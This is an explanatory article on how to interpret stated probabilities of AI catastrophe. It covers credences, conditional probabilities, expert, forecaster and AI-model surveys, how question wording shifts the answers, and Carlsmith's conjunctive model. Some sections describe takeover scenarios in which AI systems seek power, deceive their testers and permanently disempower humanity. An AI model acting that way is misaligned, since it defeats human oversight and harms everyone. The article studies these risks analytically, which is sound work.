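# How confident to be about unlikely but catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI

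## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think it could end in disaster for humanity, and they often state the probability as a percentage. This figure is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the figure at 99.99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

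For years such figures circulated mainly among researchers, but in September 2026 they reached a wider public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 8 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed him. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

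Critics replied within days. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the number was not based on any data, model or observation. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign", and Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, made a similar complaint. This is a fair description of where the number came from. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts his own figure at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. But a guess of this kind may still mean something definite.

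### Credence, frequency and model output

Some probabilities are calculated from past cases. For example, an analyst can estimate an airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash by dividing fatal accidents by flights over decades of records. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes in a footnote that humanity has gone extinct zero times, so anyone who takes "probability" to mean a frequency in past cases has no way to calculate one for extinction.

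Other percentages come from a model. Weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions, and if it rains in 30 of 100 runs, they can justify a forecast of 30 percent. They find out the next day whether it rained, and they correct the model over the years. Gold gives epidemiology during COVID as another example, since epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and tested biological mechanisms. People can model AI catastrophe too, but for now they have to fill in most of the inputs by judgment.

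Hubinger's number is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The meaning of a credence is usually explained through choices. For example, Hubinger could be asked to choose between winning a prize if the claim is true and winning the same prize if a ball drawn blind from an urn is red, where 10 of the urn's 100 balls are red. If he has no preference, his credence in the claim is 10 percent. With extinction the prize has to stay imaginary, since nobody would be there to collect it, but a person can still ask himself whether extinction is more or less likely than drawing a red ball.

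People routinely assign probabilities to one-off events. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet, in *how do we make uncertainty usable*, gives the example of bankruptcy. A given company cannot go bankrupt often enough to yield a frequency, but investors still estimate the probability and factor it into the share price. The comparison shows that a probability can be meaningful without a frequency behind it. It is weaker evidence that a probability of extinction is reliable, because investors can look at thousands of other bankruptcies and lose money when they are wrong.

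Much of the September quarrel came from people mistaking a speaker's subjective estimate for a number produced by an established method. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that when an expert gives a percentage in his own field, listeners assume he used a well-understood procedure, because that is how they get rain forecasts and surgery odds. He imagines a financial adviser who puts the chance of a portfolio going bust at 0.05 percent and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely reported a credence. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared Hubinger's figure with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs, which can be estimated from decades of results and will be settled by the end of the season. Axios' *AI's extinction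 debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

### Odds and conditional probability

Arguments about AI catastrophe often use odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20 percent is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Hubinger's 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. In everyday speech "odds" often means probability, but the two differ more as the probability rises. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1.

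A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The notation is P(B|A), read "the probability of B given A", and the definition is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If it rains on 20 mornings out of 100, and a commuter's train runs late on 10 of those 20, the probability of a late train given rain is 10/20, or 50 percent. The probability that a morning has both rain and a late train is only 10 percent. Quoting the 50 percent without mentioning rain would badly overstate how often the train is late.

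Claims about AI often have this form, and the "if" is easy to drop when repeating them. In the week of Hubinger's post, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Axios quoted the sentence in full. A reader could agree with this and still have a low p(doom) because they think that nobody will build such a system soon or that alignment will have improved by then.

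### Outcome, time horizon, cause and conditions

A sincere credence can still tell a listener very little if the claim it attaches to is vague. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasts for decades, found that pundits constantly warned of a coming "currency crisis" or the like without defining it or naming a date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) summarizes his remedy as tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Someone who states a probability of AI catastrophe also needs to specify the cause and the assumed conditions, which matter as much as the measure and the deadline.

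The outcome is the most loosely defined part of a stated probability of AI catastrophe. "Doom" can mean human extinction, a global catastrophe, or an existential catastrophe. Surveys commonly define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive, or over 800 million, usually within five years. An existential catastrophe is extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies catastrophes by whether humanity could recover, so a totalitarian regime nobody could ever remove counts as existential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if civilization recovered. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anybody, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one under the survey definition.

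Speakers and reporters switch between these outcomes, sometimes within a sentence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Shendruk's table of p(doom) figures, which defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, lists Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. He may well believe that too, but it is a much stronger claim than the one he made to Axios.

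The time horizon is the date by which the event must happen for the forecast to count as right. In the September posts, Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", Hubinger "within the next decade" and Marks "in the next few years". The first two sound alike but end about six years apart. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly, then a few lines later restated his claim as a greater than 10 percent chance of destruction by 2030. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would be about 1 percent a year, or a little over 4 percent by the end of 2030. On that assumption, the restatement more than doubled the probability by 2030. The overstatement was probably larger, because Hubinger is worried about systems that do not exist yet, which puts more of his 10 percent in the later years.

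Stated probabilities also differ in which causes of catastrophe they cover. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into misuse, where people use AI to do harm; misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend; and systemic risks, which arise without anyone intending them as AI spreads through economies and institutions. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, some people count only misaligned AI in their figure and others also count misuse, so only some figures include the risk of a terrorist designing a pathogen with an AI system's help. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says at the start that he means extinction by AI, not extinction in general. Hubinger narrowed his claim in a follow-up post, which Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reproduced. He thinks the risk from present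 models is low and fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how such a system would kill everyone.

Speakers mention the conditions on their estimates least often. The most common condition is that somebody builds very powerful AI. Hubinger's figure appears to be unconditional, so it already includes the chance he gives to superintelligence not arriving within the decade. If he put the chance of superintelligence by 2036 at 50 percent, and saw no danger without it, his figure given superintelligence would have to be above 20 percent. Another condition is how people respond to the danger. Malcolm Sharpe, commenting as a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, uses the example of an asteroid. An estimate of the risk from asteroids is lower if it allows for people noticing one and diverting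 it. But even someone certain that they would succeed could not conclude that the effort is unnecessary, since the estimate is low because of it. Similarly, a low p(doom) that depends on governments stepping in does not show that they don't need to.

Two of Hubinger's estimates show why these distinctions matter. Wright reports that Hubinger once put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80 percent, but gives no time frame for the catastrophe. Hubinger's newer figure, "more than 10 percent", is a lower bound on the probability that every human dies within ten years. One person could hold both estimates at the same time, so the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether he changed his mind.

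### Two people at 2 and 20 percent

People who agree about the risk from AI can still state very different probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose Ana says her p(doom) is 2 percent, meaning the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036. Ben says his is 20 percent, meaning the chance that, if somebody builds superintelligence by 2100, AI causes an existential catastrophe by then. Both count every cause that involves AI, and both think the danger is negligible without superintelligence.

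Suppose they also believe that there is an 80 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2100, and that a quarter of the total danger falls before the end of 2036. Suppose they agree, too, that half of the catastrophes that come that early leave everyone dead by that date, while the other half leave people alive but permanently without control. Ben's answer can then be converted into Ana's in three steps.

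| Question | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if somebody builds superintelligence by then (Ben) | starting point | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, with no "if" | 20% × 0.8 | 16% |
| Existential catastrophe by the end of 2036 | 16% × 0.25 | 4% |
| Everyone dead by the end of 2036 (Ana) | 4% × 0.5 | 2% |

Ana and Ben could argue about which of them is the alarmist without disagreeing about anything. It is just as easy to mistake different views for the same one. Axios presented Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction as an earlier version of Hubinger's position, but didn't say what period Hinton's estimate covered. If Hinton meant "ever" and his estimate is closer to 10 percent, he could be much less worried about the next ten years than Hubinger is.

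### Small probabilities

Even when two people answer the same question, percentage points can mislead about how far apart they are. Estimates of 0.1 percent and 1 percent differ by 0.9 points, as do estimates of 50 percent and 50.9 percent. The second difference is rarely worth arguing over, but the first is the difference between one chance in 1,000 and one in 100. The odds rise from 1:999 to 1:99, about a factor of ten. The same increase in odds would take an estimate of 50 percent to about 91 percent.

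Most people would call both 0.1 and 1 percent "unlikely", so ordinary words hide a tenfold difference. Valentine considers having researchers say "a small but serious chance" instead of a number, but concedes that this loses the estimate itself. That loss matters when the outcome is so large. Gowers remarks that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. That figure is right only if he means 0.1 percentage points. Cutting a 10 percent risk by 0.1 percent of itself would save about 800,000.

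### Calibration and the people who forecast

Whether anyone can tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 1 percent risk depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. If she gave 10 percent to 200 events and 40 of them happened, her 10 percent forecasts were too low. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

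Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so no single event can show that a person is calibrated. If everyone is still alive in September 2036, that will not prove Hubinger's statement wrong, because "more than 10 percent" is consistent with survival being more likely than not. Harford notes that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

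People who want a better-informed credence than their own usually turn to superforecasters or domain experts. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, on questions that resolve within months or a few years. A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of the forecast, here usually AI or catastrophic risk, and may have no forecasting record. It is not obvious who counts as an expert on AI killing everyone. Gold complains that the people who give these figures are often young programmers who know alignment but have no broad experience of biology, infrastructure, government or how complex systems fail. He is right that the question involves all of those fields, but it depends equally on what AI systems will be able to do in ten years, which is outside the expertise of an epidemiologist or a power-grid engineer.

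## What experts, forecasters and AI models have answered, and how the question shapes the answer

One way to avoid deciding who counts as an expert is to ask several kinds of people the same question. LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, started in June 2025 with more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its ninth survey, run from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about catastrophe. The main question, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was how likely AI is to be the direct cause of a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

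The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, collected forecasts that assumed slow AI progress, forecasts that assumed rapid progress, and forecasts that made no assumption about speed. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the forecasts that made no assumption about speed.

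| Median LEAP expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Half the experts answered above the median and half below. The institute says that risk is roughly five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10 percent threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

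The experts also disagreed about what "caused by AI" covers. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of one caused by AI. Experts who attributed most of the total to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw large risks that don't involve AI. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of a pandemic but give different probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI.

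### Answers from AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting similar questions to AI models. Its dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. Each week, every model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard shows the median of the four forecasts.

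When the dashboard launched, its four models' median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population was 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5 percent. A median of four numbers is the midpoint of the middle two, so replacing one model can change it a lot. If a second model at 1.5 percent replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median for 2050 would fall from 6 percent to between 3 and 4 percent, even though no model had changed its forecast.

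The institute also asks each model for a forecast that assumes AI advances faster than the model predicts. When AI capability in March 2027 was assumed to reach a level that the models gave only a 25 percent chance of being exceeded, the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The LEAP experts also think faster progress brings more danger. The institute argues that such forecasts should be taken seriously because the best models now come close to superforecasters on its benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions, but that result does not show how well they forecast very rare events.

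In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The question set no deadline, and the models had no web access. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent.

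Kauk took his wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 1,321 people answered this question. Their median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The answers predate all the models on the AIRO dashboard, so they are better evidence of what the field thought in 2023 than of what it thinks now.

The close agreement among the models gives little support to the 10 percent figure. Of the explanations they wrote, 18 percent mentioned surveys, polls, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers largely reflect published human estimates and choices that developers made in training. If most of the 241 models were trained on the same texts, their answers do not amount to 241 separate opinions. These influences do not as easily explain why the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0 percent among the cheapest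 to 13.2 percent among the most expensive. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates may reflect something missing from the others' answers, but price is only a rough guide to capability.

### One panel at 0.3 and 62 percent

The most alarming recent survey result comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome if organizations and governments add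 no new safeguards. Even with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

The table lists these answers from lowest to highest.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 | 2% (median) |
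| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming rapid progress | The same | 2050 | 5% (median) |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| AIRO, four AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% (median) |
| 241 AI models, 2026 (Kauk) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
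| 272 experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 200, but both come from the LEAP experts in the same survey. The difference reflects the wording of the questions rather than a change in the experts' views on AI. The question that produced the highest figure set a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, instead of more than 800 million deaths, and its deadline was twenty years later.

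The Delphi result also looks less extreme when compared with a LEAP question that matches it more closely. Its figure of 21.5 percent by 2030 is far above LEAP's 0.3 percent by the same year, but a "catastrophic" outcome in the Delphi study need not kill anybody. The severity scale that MIT FutureTech published puts a $100 billion loss in the same top category as an existential threat to humanity. Experts were told to go by whichever type of harm was most severe, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and hurt no one would count.

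LEAP's experts used the same $100 billion threshold in their 62 percent forecast, and they gave such an event a one in four chance of happening by 2031. If the one in four assumes that the event happens before the end of 2050, the overall probability by 2031 is about 16 percent (0.62 × 0.25); otherwise it is 25 percent. The Delphi panel's 21.5 percent falls between the two, but the comparison is rough because that figure covers only one of the 24 risks. Adding the probabilities of all 24 would not give the total risk, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped make a bioweapon would plausibly belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

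Even forecasting specialists compare answers to different questions. The institute opened its announcement of AIRO by contrasting the LEAP medians of 0.3 and 2 percent with a 25 percent chance of human extinction, which it attributed to Dario Amodei. Amodei's 25 percent was for things going "really, really badly", so the institute was comparing a precise outcome with an undefined one and presenting the gap as a disagreement about risk.

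Some disagreement remains even when the questions match. LEAP's experts and the AIRO models answered nearly the same question about 2050, and the models' median was three times as high. The 2023 researchers all read the same question, yet some answered 0 percent and others 70 percent or more. The question set no deadline, so they could have interpreted it differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole range. Differences in wording explain much of the gap between surveys' headline figures, but much less of the gap between people within a survey.

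### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's organizers once mistook a predicted share of votes for a probability when reporting a result. In 2025 they gave the panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The organizers asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would pick each description, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. For rapid progress the average expert answered 23 percent, which the organizers reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

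Readers objected that a panelist in 2030 might choose the rapid description because it is the closest of the three, even if half of what it describes has not happened. They also objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23 of every 100 panelists will pick "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23 percent chance that all of them will pick it and a 77 percent chance that none will. Both could answer 23, but the first is certain that "rapid" will not win a majority, while the second thinks there is a 23 percent chance that it will.

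The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the finding, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The distinction still matters for anyone reading the 2026 results, because combining the forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one requires the probability of each scenario, and the 23 percent is easy to mistake for the probability of the rapid one.

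### Percentages and "1 in N"

The form in which people are asked to answer can also change their answers greatly, even when the question means the same thing. The clearest case comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters debated existential risks for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

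The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The graduates' answer fell between the two, which at first suggested that the public could forecast this risk as well as specialists. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls wondering whether the tournament had taught anybody anything.

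The institute then went back to people from the same group and showed them a list of ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance" of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than the 2 percent they had given before.

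Nobody had offered these people a new argument about AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain people to move their estimates toward a number they have just seen. Titotal thinks that asking for a percentage may also anchor people, but upward, toward 1 percent or more, because the percentages they see in daily life are mostly between 1 and 100 and hardly anyone writes 0.00001 percent.

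The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained, which hints that the list influenced their answers. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated, or they may only have meant that the risk is very low and picked the bottom of the list to say so. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" is a vague opinion that should not go into a calculation, and the same may be true of the original 2 percent.

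Karger's example of the opposite problem is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. A New York Times journalist asked for her probability that AI causes human extinction. As Karger retells it, she said she was an optimist and would lean toward a lower risk, then answered "Maybe like 15%." Many people who work with such numbers consider 15 percent alarming.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" format on superforecasters or specialists. The effect is probably much smaller for them, because many specialists had settled on a figure before anyone surveyed them, and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. But even an effect thousands of times smaller could matter. If the format lowered the LEAP experts' answers by a factor of ten, their 2 percent for 2050 would become 0.2 percent.

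### Finding a better way to ask

Researchers can compare ways of asking about small probabilities by using rare events whose frequency is known. Karger demonstrated this when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him. He asked her for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger told her the right answer is around 1 in 50,000.

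A reference figure helped here because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning. Comparing AI-caused extinction with lightning is much harder, and people who can't do it may just give the reference figure as their answer. Karger described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that tests different ways of asking for low probabilities on questions with known answers. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate low probabilities than others. Karger did not know whether that result would hold up, or whether thinking hard about a rare event produces a better forecast than answering off the cuff.

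### Round numbers and the modest 5 percent

Someone who believes the risk is 0.3 percent but answers in whole percentages has to say either 0 or 1 percent, which is more than triple their estimate. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 tournament forecasters put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at exactly 0. Few people would defend that as a literal belief, since it means that no evidence could change their minds. Most of the seven probably rounded down. Rounding distorts short-term forecasts most, because their probabilities are smallest. The LEAP median of 0.08 percent for 2030 under slow progress would become 0.

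Other people round up out of modesty. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and feels that 99 percent confidence in either direction would be arrogant, so he says 5 percent. Geological evidence suggests about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. His mistake was to treat his ignorance as a reason to think the eruption fairly likely.

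The example works because geologists can supply a better number. There is no such record for AI, so an answer of 5 percent could be the same mistake Ed made or a considered judgment. One way to tell is to ask the same person about a dozen other disasters. If they say 5 percent for most of them, the figure probably reflects a habit.

A published estimate of 5 percent can also influence other people's estimates. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's guess might become the moderate position in a community as others adjust their answers toward it. The tournament's organizers may have encouraged this by accident, because their briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk and four of them were 5 percent. The AI specialists' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, which fits an anchor near 5. However, the superforecasters had the same briefing, and their median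 was 0.38 percent. Either they resisted the anchor or they had a low opinion of the people whose estimates set it.

### Mean and median

The 2023 researchers' mean answer was 16 percent and their median was 5 percent, so a journalist could truthfully report either figure as AI researchers' estimate of the risk. A few high answers can pull the mean far above the median. If ten people answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 70 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 15.2 percent, with the two highest answers making up almost three quarters of the total. If the last person moved from 70 to 99 percent, the mean would rise to 18.1 percent and the median would not change.

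Changes to the lowest estimates barely affect the median or the mean. If the two people who answered 1 percent decided they really meant one in a million, the median would still be 5 percent and the mean would only fall to 15.0 percent. A survey's average can therefore stay steady while some respondents' answers are off by a factor of 10,000.

The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is useful to someone who regards every respondent as equally likely to be right and doesn't want to ignore the worried minority. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median can mislead, and the Delphi percentages are means while the LEAP percentages are medians. In a group as divided as the 2023 researchers, using the mean rather than the median would alone create a threefold difference.

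### Who agrees to answer

A survey average describes only the people who took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on questionnaires that 89 people completed before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and they had just heard the case for the book's conclusion. They were also answering on the assumption that AI development goes ahead unimpeded, which would raise almost anyone's estimate.

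Selection is harder to spot in a panel of specialists. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in arguments about the end of the world, or unusually willing to believe them.

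This does not show whether their estimates were too high. Some people probably enter the field because they are already worried, which would make a survey of specialists overstate the risk a neutral person would infer from the same evidence. Others probably become worried by studying the evidence, and leaving them out would remove the best-informed respondents. Separating the two effects would require a record of what people believed before they entered the field, which a survey taken at a single moment doesn't provide.

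LEAP's organizers recruited from several professions, which guards against one kind of selection bias. In the first three surveys, they compared how computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists answered questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Profession seems to matter little to such forecasts. We don't know whether the people who turned down the invitation would have answered differently.

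## Turning a scenario with many steps into one probability

Surveys collect people's overall probability estimates but little of the reasoning behind them. One way to show that reasoning is with a conjunctive model. This breaks a catastrophe into steps that must all happen, estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the estimates.

### The chain rule

The definition of conditional probability can be rearranged to give P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Treating "A and B" as a single event and applying the same formula again brings in a third step:

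P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Suppose a traveler will miss a wedding if it snows heavily overnight, the airport closes and the trains stop. The chance of heavy snow is 20 percent. If it snows, there is a 50 percent chance that the airport closes, and if it snows and the airport closes, there is an 80 percent chance that the trains stop. By the chain rule, her chance of missing the wedding this way is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8 percent.

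Each factor must be the probability of its step given that the earlier steps have happened, because multiplying by the earlier factors already excludes the cases where they didn't. Out of 100 such nights, 20 have heavy snow, and the second factor applies only to those 20. If the airport also closes on 1 percent of nights without snow, it closes on about 11 percent of all nights. A traveler who used 11 percent instead of 50 would get a total below 2 percent, because she would be counting the chance of no snow twice.

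People can look up what usually happens after it snows, but to estimate the later factors in an AI scenario, they have to imagine that several unprecedented things have already gone wrong and judge how likely the next step would be in that world.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to do this for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, humanity permanently loses control to AI systems that seek power because their objectives are flawed and power would help achieve them.

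His argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each of his premises assumes that the ones above it in the table are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
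|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failure: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
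| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65 percent for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. On incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the jobs people want AI to do. His 20 percent doubt about this step mostly reflected the possibility that collections of specialized systems would do those jobs without anything that acts like an agent.

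Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40 percent, even though he thought a fully aligned system would be very hard to build. The premise uses a lower standard, which a system meets if it would not seek power in the situations it actually encounters, and its makers can partly control those situations. A dangerous system also has to look good enough for somebody to deploy it, and Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many of those that don't actively deceive their testers.

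If all that has happened, people are probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. He expected the least careful developers to deploy them and others to follow for fear of being left behind, so he gave high-impact failure 65 percent. He gave disempowerment only 40 percent, because the $1 trillion of damage that counts as high-impact failure is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. His 95 percent for catastrophe is a judgment about what the future would be worth without humans in charge, and he admitted that he had not thought about it very much.

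An appendix to the report gives a good example of conditioning. Carlsmith cut the argument to three premises, leaving out incentives, and his figure for alignment difficulty fell from 40 to 35 percent. Without strong incentives, he reasoned, a dangerous system is less likely to seem worth deploying. Given an 80 percent chance of strong incentives, the two figures are consistent if he puts alignment difficulty at 15 percent when incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35. The six-premise version needs the 40 percent figure, because its estimate of alignment difficulty assumes strong incentives.

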